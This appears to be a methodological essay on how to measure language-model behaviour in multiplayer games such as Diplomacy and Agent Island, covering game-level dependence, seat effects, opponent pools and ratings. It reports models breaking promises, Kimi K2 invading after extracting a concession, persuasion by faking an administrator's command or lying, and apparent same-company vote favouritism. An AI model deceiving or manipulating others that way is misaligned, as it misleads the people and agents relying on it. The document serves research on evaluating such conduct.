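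The invented model from earlier broke 45 per cent of its promises on average over eight games. If it made 100 promises in each game, treating all 800 as independent would give a 95 per cent interval of about 42 to 48 per cent. The interval calculated from the eight games was 29 to 61 per cent. With that much variation between games, ρ is about 0.13 and the design effect is about 14. A researcher who used the narrow interval would wrongly report that the model clearly keeps more promises than it breaks.

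Sometimes the dependence is nearly total. In the matrix games of Lorè and colleagues, each agent had nine chances to switch between two choices. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of the Qwen agents switched at every chance. Once an observer has seen such an agent switch a few times, the remaining switches add almost no information.

The same problem affects studies in which several agents react to one event. Casey and colleagues, who ran the Four Bridges game about a deadly room, examined how agents respond to an honest warning about the room. The 237 agents who received a warning came from 79 runs, with three in each. The three agents in a run hear the same warning and can discuss it. Depending on how strongly they influence each other, the 237 agents are equivalent to between 79 and 237 independent ones.

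*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) places models in a hierarchy with managers, private messages and elections. It measures cooperation by pooling every agent in every round, and deception by the share of promise-containing messages that a detector flags. It runs five independent trials of 20 rounds for each combination of model and rules. If the correlation between messages within a trial (ρ) is 0.1, the pooled messages from each combination provide no more information than 50 independent messages, however many the agents send.

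Dependence is weaker for some measures. Whether a model can write a legal order probably varies less from game to game than whether it betrays an ally, so a handful of games may give a decent estimate of how often it writes illegal orders. That rate still depends somewhat on how the game goes, because a winning country has more units to command and therefore a longer prompt.

A related problem is how much weight each game gets. France might survive to 1925 in one game, making 200 promises and breaking 30 per cent of them, and be eliminated early in another, making 20 promises and breaking 80 per cent. Pooling all the promises gives a rate of about 35 per cent, while averaging the two games gives 55 per cent. The pooled rate weights every promise equally and the average weights every game equally, so they are different estimands, and a paper has to state which one it reports.

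### Resampling whole games

Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by treating the game as the unit of analysis. The simplest way is to calculate one figure per game and work only with those figures, as in the eight-game example. A more flexible way is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. It takes four steps:

1. List the games, keeping everything that happened in a game together.
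2. Draw as many games as there are in the list, at random and with replacement, so that some games appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recalculate the result from the drawn games.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated results.

The researcher should draw whole games, because drawing single promises would treat them as independent and produce the same misleadingly narrow interval as before. If two models play separate sets of games, the researcher draws from each set separately, but if they play in the same games, each draw must keep all seven seats of a game together.

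Lorè and colleagues followed this approach. Their data included about 345,000 chances to switch, but they resampled whole pairs of agents, 10,000 times for each comparison, so their intervals reflect roughly 100 pairs per condition. Murphy (2026) used a related correction, which groups votes by game, in *Agent Island*, a contest in which seven models vote each other out.

The bootstrap can't make up for having few games, and with only eight, the standard formula is safer. For the invented model's eight games, the bootstrap gives an interval of roughly 34 to 58 per cent, while the standard formula gives 29 to 61 per cent. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because the method can only reuse the games it has, and eight games are unlikely to include the most extreme results the model can produce.

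Even a properly calculated interval from a small sample can be very wide. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) compares models in ten board games, with 12 appearances for each model in each game, and resamples whole matches to calculate its intervals. A typical entry is a score of 66.7 per cent with an interval from 40.0 to 90.9. The full results contain 120 such entries, and the intervals are not adjusted for that number. Even if every interval worked as intended, about six would be expected to miss the true value.

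### How many games studies run

The table below lists the number of games behind each reported figure in studies of this kind. The last column gives half the width of a 95 per cent interval for an average over that many games, as a multiple of the standard deviation of one game. In the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues, for example, multiplying 0.47 by the standard deviation of 7.1 points gives o3 an interval of about 3.3 points either side of its average. For win rates, the column is only a rough guide.

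| Study | Game | Games behind each figure | Half-width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhtin and colleagues | Diplomacy, Cicero against people | 40 | 0.32 |
| Every | Diplomacy, contest of 18 models | not stated | unknown |
| Duffy and colleagues, scores | Diplomacy | 20 per model | 0.47 |
| Duffy and colleagues, promises | Diplomacy | 8 per model | 0.84 |
| Duffy and colleagues, prompts | Diplomacy | 10 per version | 0.72 |
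| Apart Research | So Long Sucker | 10 to 43 per version | 0.72 to 0.31 |
| *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* | Managers, workers and elections | 5 per combination | 1.24 |
| *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* | Ten board games | 12 per model and game | 0.64 |
| Casey and colleagues | Four Bridges | 49 per model and version | 0.29 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Simplified Risk | 162 per version | 0.16 |
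| Murphy | Agent Island | 1 to 289 per model (999 in total) | 0.12 at best |
| Lorè and colleagues | Matrix games | 100 pairs per combination | 0.20 |

In this list, the studies with the most games per reported result use short games, and those using full Diplomacy have at most 40. Studies from 2026 are not always larger than older ones. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* covers more combinations of models and rules than most, but has only five trials of each, which leaves a confidence interval wider than the scatter between single games.

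A few games can be enough if the effect is large. When Duffy and colleagues gave Devstral-Small, playing France, a prompt that strongly encouraged attacking, it won nine of ten games, up from three of ten with the old prompt. If the prompt had made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 50 (by Fisher's exact test). The size of the improvement remains uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 11 to 60 per cent with the old prompt and from about 60 to 98 per cent with the new one.

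Cicero's 40 games also support the main conclusion drawn from them. Its average score was 11.5 points above an equal share of 14.3 per cent. The standard error would be about 6.9 points in the worst case, where Cicero took either everything or nothing in each game, and it was probably smaller because players often split the score. Cicero also finished second among the 19 players who completed at least five games. Its first place in a tournament is weaker evidence. The tournament ranked its 21 participants by the average of their best three games out of a maximum of six. Only six participants played five or more games, so the others had fewer chances to produce three good results.

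Some of the most quoted claims are published without the number of games behind them. In its launch announcement, Every wrote that it had tested its 18 models across "countless games" and that Claude Opus 4 had refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how many games Claude played. A model that betrays someone in one game out of three would get through five games without a betrayal about 13 per cent of the time. If Claude had played 20 games without a betrayal, its true betrayal rate could still be as high as one game in seven.

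## How much of a result comes from the seat?

Playing more games narrows a confidence interval, but it doesn't correct a comparison in which one model had better starting positions. In Diplomacy, the seven seats differ in how exposed they are, how many unowned centres they can reach early, and who their neighbours are.

### What each seat starts with

England is an island, so no other country can reach it by land. Turkey sits in a corner and borders only Russia. France and Italy border two countries each, while Austria, Germany and Russia border three. Italy and Austria are the only countries whose home centres touch (Venice is next to Trieste), so either can attack the other on the first turn.

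Josh Burton counted who owned each supply centre in 8,525 Diplomacy games between people, and The Diplomatic Pouch, an online magazine for players of the game, published the results. At the end of the first year, France held Spain in 81 per cent of games and Portugal in 79 per cent, and no other country ever held either. Belgium, which lies between England, France and Germany, belonged to France in 27 per cent of games, Germany in 23, England in 21 and nobody in the rest. Italy had taken Trieste from Austria in 14 per cent of games.

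### Win rates in human games

Burton's magazine column, *The Statistician*, gives win rates for games that people played by email, with and without negotiation. A member of the webDiplomacy site collected the results of 37,831 of its games and posted them in a forum thread, *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?* The table gives the percentage of games that each seat won outright. Most of the other games ended in draws.

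| Seat | Countries it borders | Burton, negotiation (4,516 games) | Burton, no negotiation (4,262 games) | webDiplomacy (37,831 games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 3 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| England | 0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| France | 2 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Germany | 3 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| Italy | 2 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Russia | 3 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Turkey | 1 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 10.8 |

Italy comes last in every column, but the best seat depends on whether players can negotiate. Russia leads when they can and drops to fifth when they can't. Burton explains that Russia is the only country that cannot guarantee itself an unowned centre in the first year, so it has to negotiate for one. France can take Spain and Portugal without anyone's agreement, and it gains the most in games without negotiation. Turning negotiation off, as Duffy and colleagues did with o3 and Kimi K2, therefore also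 changes the advantage a seat gives.

The human figures have their own biases. Players in the webDiplomacy thread pointed out that the full set includes many beginners, and that Russia profits when opponents forget to send in their moves. The member who posted the figures then narrowed them to 295 games with high stakes, a rough sign of experienced players, and Germany came first with 14 wins to Italy's six. He warned that the data might contain errors, and even if they are accurate, two equal seats would produce a split that uneven about one time in nine. Tarzan also notes in *Assigning Powers* that many groups don't assign countries at random. If strong players tend to ask for France, its win rate will overstate the advantage of the position.

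These gaps are small compared with the luck of a single game. If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the result of one game in Burton's negotiated set has a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. The seven seats' win rates have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The seat therefore accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the variance in who wins, or 0.9 per cent in games without negotiation. Detecting the gap between France and Italy in negotiated games would take roughly 1,000 games from each seat.

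Seats seem to differ more in how long players survive than in how often they win. The World Diplomacy Database, which covers tournament and league games, appears to list eliminations by country. In 2010, for example, the listed rate was 34 per cent of games for Austria and 14 per cent for France. Duffy and colleagues' Game Score rewards survival, so the seat probably affects it more than it affects win rates.

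### When programs play

A seat may be worth more or less to a language model than to a person. Duffy and colleagues' benchmark tests only France, so it can't compare seats, but *RuleSmith* (2026) allows a comparison in a much simpler game inspired by Civilization, played on a small grid. The two sides are unequal. The Empire has farmers and soldiers, and the Nomads have fast cavalry. A program adjusts 12 numerical rules, such as the damage a soldier does, until two given models win about equally often.

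The researchers did this for four pairings of a small and a large version of the same model (2 billion and 8 billion parameters), then played 100 games with each pairing under each of the four sets of rules. The last column is the average of the two before it.

| Rules tuned for (Empire v. Nomads) | Empire's wins, small v. small | Large model's wins as Empire against small | Large model's wins as Nomads against small | Large model's average |
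|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small v. small | 48 | 73 | 68 | 70.5 |
| Small v. large | 81 | 91 | 53 | 72 |
| Large v. small | 37 | 52 | 94 | 73 |
| Large v. large | 53 | 81 | 76 | 78.5 |

Under the second set of rules, two copies of the same small model split their games 81 to 19. The large model beat the small one 91 times as the Empire but only 53 times as the Nomads, so testing only one side would have shown either a very large advantage or almost none. Averaged over both sides, the large model won between 70.5 and 78.5 per cent of its games under each of the four sets of rules, and chance could explain most of that variation. The lopsided rules were deliberately tuned for unequal players, but the game's default settings were lopsided too, with the Empire winning 11 per cent of 300 games.

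Opponents can also change which seats are good. *What is the best country in bot games?* reports a webDiplomacy member's results from playing 19 games in each seat against the site's bots, which were probably not language models. He won 12 games as Turkey, 11 as Italy and 3 as Austria. Italy was his second-best seat, although it is the worst in games between people. He attributed Turkey's success partly to the Italian bot's habit of attacking Austria, which kept Italy and Austria from allying against him.

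In *49 games against bots results*, another member, FxFocus (2020), reports playing seven games from each seat, winning four as France and drawing all seven as Turkey. That gap in wins would arise by chance about one time in 14, and it is the largest of the 21 gaps between pairs of seats, so seven games per seat are far too few to rank the seats.

### Whom a seat can help or betray

For claims about alliances, the seat matters more because it determines a player's neighbours than because it gives an advantage. In a later column, Burton calculated how often each country won the games in which a particular rival survived. France won 10.3 per cent of all 10,953 games, but 3.2 per cent of those in which England survived and 15.4 per cent of those in which Turkey did. Turkey won 8.3 per cent overall, 1.9 per cent when Austria survived and 13.3 per cent when England did.

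The map explains the pattern. A line that is easy to defend divides the 34 centres into two halves of 17, with England, France and Germany on one side and Austria, Italy and Turkey on the other. Russia has home centres on both sides. A winner usually takes most of its own half and at least one centre across the line, so it needs its neighbours' centres. A distant country is more useful to it alive, because that country keeps other rivals busy. The survival figures show whom a winner normally has to attack. They don't prove that eliminating England improves France's chances, since a France that is winning for any reason will usually have eliminated England.

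If France promises England peace, it will probably have to break that promise to win. It could keep the same promise to Turkey all game with little harm to its chances. The same model could therefore break promises often in one seat and rarely in another without any difference in character.

The seat also determines which promises a player can make. Germany can usually keep Russia out of Sweden in the first year by moving a fleet from Denmark, so Russia has to ask Germany for a favour that Italy can't grant. In the games that The Diplomatic Pouch analysed, Russia's average share of the points (one per game, split equally if several players draw) was about 8 percentage points higher when it took Sweden than when Sweden stayed unowned, and Germany's was 2 percentage points lower. A German player who breaks a promise to let Russia in gains little and harms Russia a lot, while a model playing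 Italy never faces that choice.

In Diplomacy, a country's best ally for reaching a draw may also be its worst ally for winning outright. Another set of 635 games in The Diplomatic Pouch includes 320 draws. England and France shared 101 of them, more than any other pair, but only slightly more than the roughly 90 expected if each seat's draws were matched with partners at random. Italy and Turkey shared 36, well below the expected 50. *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy* lists the seven groups that shared draws most often, and none of them includes Austria or Italy. A model playing England may thus betray France if its prompt sets an outright win as the goal, but keep the alliance if the prompt accepts draws. A researcher has to hold both the seat and the goal constant before attributing a betrayal to the model.

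### Country names and turn order

A seat's name may also affect how a model plays. Besides acting like a typical Diplomacy player, a model told "You are Germany" may draw on histories of the First World War and on strategy advice for that country. Burton, for instance, advises England to befriend Germany and later backstab it. If a model playing England attacks Germany, it may be reasoning from the map, repeating strategy advice or acting out history.

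In Diplomacy, researchers can separate the effect of a seat's position from the effect of its name by changing the names and leaving the map alone. They can use neutral names, such as Country 1 to Country 7, or shuffle the real ones, so that the player in Turkey's corner might be called Germany. A habit of breaking promises comes from the position if it stays with the corner, and from the name if it moves with the name. The provinces need new names too, because a model could identify Germany from "Munich".

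Renaming may make the model lose useful knowledge about openings and write more illegal orders, so a lower score under neutral names wouldn't show that it had been playing a role. Comparing the share of promises it breaks in each position is a better test. Researchers who only want to compare models can skip renaming if every model plays under every name equally often.

In turn-based games, a player's seat includes its place in the turn order. The player who moves first may take undefended territory, and the player who follows a careless opponent can exploit that opponent's mistakes. The two sides in *RuleSmith* alternate moves, so their win rates may reflect turn order as well as their units. Diplomacy avoids this problem because players submit orders simultaneously, and in the harness of Duffy and colleagues they also send messages simultaneously. A harness that called the models one after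 another and showed each the earlier messages would give the last speaker an advantage.

### Two equal models with different win rates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every model wins 30 per cent of its games as France and 10 per cent as Italy. Two equally good models play 20 games each, but Model A gets France 15 times and Model B five times.

| | Games as France | Games as Italy | Expected wins | Win rate |
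|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 | 5 | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 | 25% |
| Model B | 5 | 15 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 15% |

Two identical models each win 30 per cent of their games as France and 10 per cent as Italy, but Model A looks 10 points better because it played France more often. Playing more games in the same proportions would only make this false gap look more significant. With 400 games each, it would be about 3.6 standard errors from zero, and the study would report a highly significant difference. Comparing the models seat by seat removes the error.

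### Ways to assign the seats

Giving every model the same seat removes the differences between seats from the scatter of results. If those differences are as small for language models as they are in human win rates, this reduces the scatter only slightly, though the reduction may be larger for scores that reward survival. But the results then support claims about that seat only. A promise-breaking rate measured as France reflects how a model treats England and Germany, whose centres it needs, and may not predict how it would behave as Turkey, in the corner of the board.

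Drawing seats at random favours no model on average, and a confidence interval calculated from the games already accounts for the variation this adds. But seats are unevenly spread in small samples. Over 20 games, a model has about a 30 per cent chance of missing at least one of the seven seats.

Rotation balances the seats by moving every model one seat along after each game, so that each model plays each seat once in seven games. This is enough when one focal model faces six copies of the same opponent. In a two-player game, the players swap sides. For example, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested DORA, the program from *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, in 13 games from each side of a two-player version of Diplomacy between France and Austria. In this version, France wins only about a third of games between similar programs, although it is one of the best seats when seven people play.

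Rotating seven different models through the countries doesn't remove the effect of each model's neighbours. If every model moves one place down the same list each game, Model 0 and Model 1 are always in consecutive seats, so Model 1 plays France whenever Model 0 plays England. If Model 1 is unusually treacherous, Model 0 will have a bad record as England for reasons unrelated to its own play.

Seven models can sit in seven seats in 5,040 ways, and 42 of these are enough to balance the neighbours. Number the models 0 to 6, and number the seats in alphabetical order from Austria (0) to Turkey (6). Choose *a* from 1 to 6 and *b* from 0 to 6, and put model *x* in seat

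*ax* + *b* (mod 7)

where "mod 7" means dividing by 7 and keeping the remainder. The 6 × 7 choices of *a* and *b* give the 42 seatings. Here are the six with *b* = 0:

| *a* | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austria | England | France | Germany | Italy | Russia | Turkey |
| 2 | Austria | France | Italy | Turkey | England | Germany | Russia |
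| 3 | Austria | Germany | Turkey | France | Russia | England | Italy |
| 4 | Austria | Italy | England | Russia | France | Turkey | Germany |
| 5 | Austria | Russia | Germany | England | Turkey | Italy | France |
| 6 | Austria | Turkey | Russia | Italy | Germany | France | England |

In the six games where Model 0 plays Austria, each of the other models plays each of the other countries once. Raising *b* by one moves every model one seat along, so Model 0 then plays England in six games balanced the same way, and so on.

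Each ordered pair of models occupies each ordered pair of seats in exactly one of the 42 games. To put model *x* in seat *s* and model *y* in seat *t*, *a* and *b* must satisfy *ax* + *b* = *s* and *ay* + *b* = *t*, modulo 7. Subtracting gives *a*(*x* − *y*) = *s* − *t*. Because 7 is prime, exactly one value of *a* from 1 to 6 solves this, and that value determines *b*.

A researcher who can't run all 42 games can pick one value of *a* at random and play its seven games, which form a complete rotation, then add more values as the budget allows. The same idea works for turn order. Of the 24 possible orders of four players, the 12 that can be reached from a given starting order by an even number of swaps put every ordered pair of players in every ordered pair of positions once.

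The 42 games balance pairs but not groups of three, so Model 0 as France will meet some combinations of models as England and Germany and not others. Balancing every group of three would take at least 210 games. The design makes the models' averages comparable, but each pair of models meets only once in each pair of seats, so it can't show how Model 0 treats Model 1 when they play France and England.

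## How much of a result comes from the opponents?

Even with a balanced seating plan, the researcher has to choose which models fill the seats. Opponents affect a model's win rate. They also affect its conduct, because a player cooperates with other players or breaks promises to them, often in response to what they did first.

Two invented models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Copycat cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move. Steady cooperates at random 60 per cent of the time, whoever its partner is. The table gives their cooperation rates in per cent.

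| | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Half of partners of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Steady | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Copycat cooperates more than Steady if more than about 56 per cent of its partners are cooperators, and less if fewer are. Each ranking is correct for its own opponent pool, the set of models from which the other players come. A claim such as "model X betrays often" is therefore incomplete unless the pool is specified.

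### Five diners and one bill

*When Agents Lie*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this with real models. Five agents play ten rounds of a small game. In each round, every agent first writes a private plan for what it will do and what it will tell the others. The agents then announce their intended moves in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier announcements, and finally choose their actual moves in private. After every round, they see what everyone did and rate each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

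The stages let the researchers separate planned deviations from changes of mind. They count a broken announcement as premeditated if the private plan already contained the deviation. The prompt may encourage planned deviations, since it asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. With five copies of one model at the table, Claude broke between 0 and 62 per cent of its announcements depending on the game, GPT-5.2 between 15 and 97, and Llama between 10 and 99. (The paper's headline range for "the same model", 0 to 98.6 per cent, joins Claude's lowest rate to Llama's highest.)

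They then put one agent of one model among four of another. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, and the cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 points of enjoyment and only 1.2 to the diner's own share of the bill, so each diner always scores higher by ordering it. But if all five order it, each gets 2 points, instead of the 3 they would get if all ordered the cheap dish. The table gives the single agent's average points per round, over 20 games for each combination. In the mixed groups, this agent announces first.

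| Single agent | With four GPT-5.2 | With four Claude Opus 4.6 | With four Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.99 |

Llama does best of the three models in self-play and worst in mixed groups, so a study using only self-play would give the wrong ranking to anyone planning to combine them.

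How often Llama cooperated by ordering the cheap dish also follows from the payoffs. Because the diners share the bill equally, anyone who orders the expensive dish ends the round exactly 5 points ahead of anyone who orders the cheap one. Llama averaged 1.55 points less than the four GPT-5.2 agents it played with. If they always ordered the expensive dish, which fits the reported payoffs, Llama ordered the cheap one in 1.55 / 5 = 31 per cent of rounds. The same calculation gives 52 per cent among Claude agents, and the figure is about 99 per cent in self-play, with the same model, game and prompt in all three cases.

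The researchers say Llama loses because it treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. The evidence for this is thin. Llama's orders matched the majority's announcements in only 52 per cent of cases among GPT-5.2 agents and 55 per cent among Claude agents, close to chance. In self-play, Llama usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so it hardly treated its own announcements as binding. GPT-5.2 did the reverse, and the two models broke promises at nearly equal rates (98 and 97 per cent), but only GPT-5.2's broken promises cost the other diners anything.

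The conference abstract reports payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points in mixed groups. That is the largest gap the Diner's Dilemma allows, and the largest average gap in the detailed results for that game is 4.49. The El Farol Bar game produced a larger gap. In that game, an agent that goes to the bar earns 10 points if fewer than half of the agents go and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent that stays home earns nothing. The payoffs imply that five Llamas almost always stayed home. One Claude agent announcing last among four Llamas averaged 8.55 points, a lead of 8.51, but agents in a group of five Claudes averaged only 0.71 each. The main text reports gaps below 0.40 for this game, which the appendix contradicts.

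Claude's honesty also changed with the other players. In the Weakest Link game, every agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Five Claude agents playing together were honest in all 1,000 decisions. One Claude agent playing with four GPT-5.2 agents had a deception rate of 60 per cent when it announced first and 13 per cent when it announced last. The appendix doesn't specify whether these rates were calculated by comparing the announcement with the plan or with the final move, but Claude's rate in self-play was zero on both measures.

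Part of the increase may come from agents adjusting to the others' announcements. An agent that announces an effort of 5, then hears lower numbers from the others, loses points if it keeps its word, which would explain why speaking first made such a difference. Adjustment can't explain the whole increase, because 57 per cent of deviations were reportedly premeditated. Each mixed rate comes from one agent in 20 games, so the individual rates are less certain than the contrast with 1,000 honest decisions.

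Researchers can also change the other players by giving them different goals, without replacing the models. Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for every agent and varied the agents' goals, which were aligned, competing or a mixture. Deceptive messages were least common in the mixed groups, at 19 per cent of the total.

### Weak, strong, mixed or identical opponents

Researchers usually fill a table in one of four ways.

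| Table | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Focal model and six copies of a weak model | How different models treat players they can beat, under equal conditions | How they behave when threatened |
| Focal model and six copies of a strong model | How models behave under pressure | What they do with a large lead |
| Seven different models | Average conduct and results across a varied pool | The effect of one opponent, unless there are very many games |
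| Self-play | How a group of identical agents gets on | Who wins, or who exploits whom |

The benchmark of Duffy and colleagues is of the first type. Every focal model plays against six copies of Devstral-Small, so their scores are comparable. But a strong model may need few allies against such players, and its promise-breaking rate mostly measures how it treats weaker neighbours.

Duffy and colleagues report that Kimi K2 was aggressive toward weak opponents and much more restrained against stronger ones. In one of their two examples, Kimi played France and threatened to invade Italy, played by Devstral-Small, unless Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied, and Kimi invaded anyway in the spring of 1908. In the other, Kimi played Turkey, and OpenAI's o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi agreed, although it could have defended the city. Kimi lost its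 last centre two years later, after offering o3 information about Italy's plans.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi was judging its opponents' strength. They don't report how often either pattern occurred, and the two games differ in more than the opponent. France was winning and Turkey was in danger, and a player in danger has good reason to be accommodating toward anyone. A fairer test would have Kimi play France against six copies of Devstral-Small and then against six copies of o3, with enough games of each to compare. Since Kimi would probably have fewer centres against o3, the test should compare moments when it was equally strong. In the o3 games, six of the seven seats would also need the more expensive model.

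Weak opponents can make a model look manipulative. Duffy and colleagues had several models play Turkey in a position where the other six countries, all played by Mistral-Small, regarded it as an enemy. Each model tried six methods of getting those countries to stop labelling Turkey an enemy. Faking an administrator's command worked 31 per cent of the time, and lying worked 11 per cent. These rates depend on Mistral-Small's gullibility as well as the persuaders' skill, and Duffy and colleagues note that other models may react differently.

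Results also depend on which players are included in the pool. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning and negotiation tests, used a test of basic skills to decide which models would play full Diplomacy. This saves money on games in which a player can't write legal orders, but the resulting claims about negotiation apply only to models that passed. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model for Diplomacy without negotiation and tested it against a pool of specialised programs, including Cicero. In the main comparison, every program played without its planning search, and a separate comparison used Cicero with search. A claim that the model outperforms Cicero therefore needs to specify whether Cicero used search. Because the players exchanged no messages, the results don't measure whether they keep promises.

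Self-play removes the need to choose an opponent, but its win rates are uninformative, and it is hard to observe a model exploiting a trusting opponent when all players have the same habits. In the So Long Sucker project, for example, Gemini's "alliance bank" trick appeared only in games against other models. Self-play is the right design for someone who plans to run many copies of one model together.

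### Turning results into ratings

When models play different opponents, their raw win rates aren't comparable. Rating systems try to correct for this by estimating each model's skill and how hard its opponents were to beat.

The best-known is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. If players A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

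where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 0.76. After each game, the system adds a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and the expected score, so beating a weak player earns little. Yao and colleagues use Elo for tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess, and warn that their ratings don't reflect how the models would perform among humans. An Elo number has meaning only within its pool.

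Elo ratings are designed for two-player games. Some people apply them to a seven-player game by treating it as 21 contests, one for each pair, but a single betrayal can decide many of these at once, so the ratings look more precise than they are. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players of online games, handles larger groups directly. It describes each player's skill with a bell curve, whose width shows how uncertain the estimate is. It assumes that a player's performance in a game is their skill plus some luck, and that players finish in order of performance. After each game, it shifts the curves and usually narrows them.

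The Plackett–Luce model is simpler. Every player *i* has a positive skill number *λ*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the probability that player *i* wins a game among *n* players is

P(*i* wins) = *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> / (*λ*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *λ*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Suppose A, B and C have skills of 3, 2 and 1. The total is 6, so A wins 3/6 = 50 per cent of games, B 33 per cent and C 17 per cent. The probability of a complete finishing order comes from removing the winner and applying the formula again to the remaining players. A finishes first, B second and C third with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. Only the ratios between skills matter, so skills of 30, 20 and 10 give the same predictions. With two players, the formula is the same as Elo's if *λ* = 10<sup>*R*/400</sup>.

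### What a rating assumes

In the example, A wins three games for every two that B wins, whether or not C is playing. This constant ratio follows from giving each model a single skill number, and it can easily fail in games with alliances.

Suppose C knows it can't win and helps B, and the win rates become 30 per cent for A, 65 for B and 5 for C. Choosing the winner in this way is called kingmaking. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to these games would give B 65 / 95 = 68 per cent of the games that either A or B wins, although A would still win 60 per cent of two-player games between them. B's rating would include the effect of C's help, so it would be wrong in games without C.

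The formula also cannot represent cycles, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. If all three meet equally often, they get equal ratings, which wrongly predict that every pairing is even. If the researcher adds a second copy of B to the pool, A's average win rate rises to 57 per cent, B's stays at 50 and C's falls to 43. A now looks best, but only because the pool contains more copies of the model it usually beats. AI developers release many closely related models, so a pool of whatever is available may well contain such near-duplicates.

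Copies of one model, or related models, may also help each other at a mixed table, because players that reason alike may find it easier to agree. Their ratings would then overstate how well each plays without the other.

### Agent Island

Murphy's *Agent Island*, published in May 2026, provides a large multiplayer rating and tests one of the rating's assumptions. In its game, which is based on the television show *Survivor*, seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every remaining player picks another for a private conversation, all of them make a public pitch to stay in, and they vote to eliminate one player. The two survivors make a final pitch, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner. Kingmaking is therefore part of the rules, and a player that wins by betraying others needs the votes of the players it betrayed.

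The dataset covers 999 games and 49 models, with no model appearing twice at a table. Murphy fitted a Plackett–Luce model in its Bayesian form, which starts with an assumption about every model's skill (here, an average of 1, with wide uncertainty) and updates it with the results. The output is a range of plausible skills instead of a single number. These are selected entries:

| Rank | Model | Skill | 95% range | Games | Wins |
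|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 152 | 68 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 249 | 77 |
| 3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 249 | 69 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 | 268 | 58 |
| 7 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.82 | 0.37–4.67 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.02–3.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 21 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.84 | 0.49–1.34 | 281 | 28 |

GPT-5.5 won 45 per cent of its games, compared with the 14 per cent expected if all players were equally likely to win. The fitted model gives a 99.8 per cent probability that GPT-5.5 is more skilled than GPT-5.2, but only a 66 per cent probability that GPT-5.2 is more skilled than GPT-5.3 Codex. Lower ranks can be misleading. GPT-5.4 Pro lost the only game it played, so its rating is still close to the starting assumption of 1, yet it ranks 20th, one place above a model that won 28 of its 281 games. Murphy's fit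 uses only the winner of each game, which he notes slows the estimation of skill. Using the order of elimination would add information, but a strong player may be eliminated early because the others fear it.

Murphy then tested whether models favour other models from their own company. In games whose two finalists came from different companies, he compared how voters from a finalist's company and other voters cast their final votes. He adjusted for the overall popularity of each company's finalists and for dependence between votes in the same game. Voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company (95 per cent interval 4.7 to 11.8).

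The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models, 10.4 for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's. Only OpenAI's effect is statistically significant on its own. Google's is larger than the overall average, but its p-value of 0.127 implies a confidence interval from about −3 to 24 points, so Google's models could have a strong preference or none.

Since the players were anonymous, the voters were probably responding to the finalists' behaviour or writing. A model may find arguments in its own style more convincing. The adjustment may also have missed something, because it treats all finalists from a company as equally popular on average. Murphy tested only the final votes, so his results don't show whether related models also protect each other from elimination.

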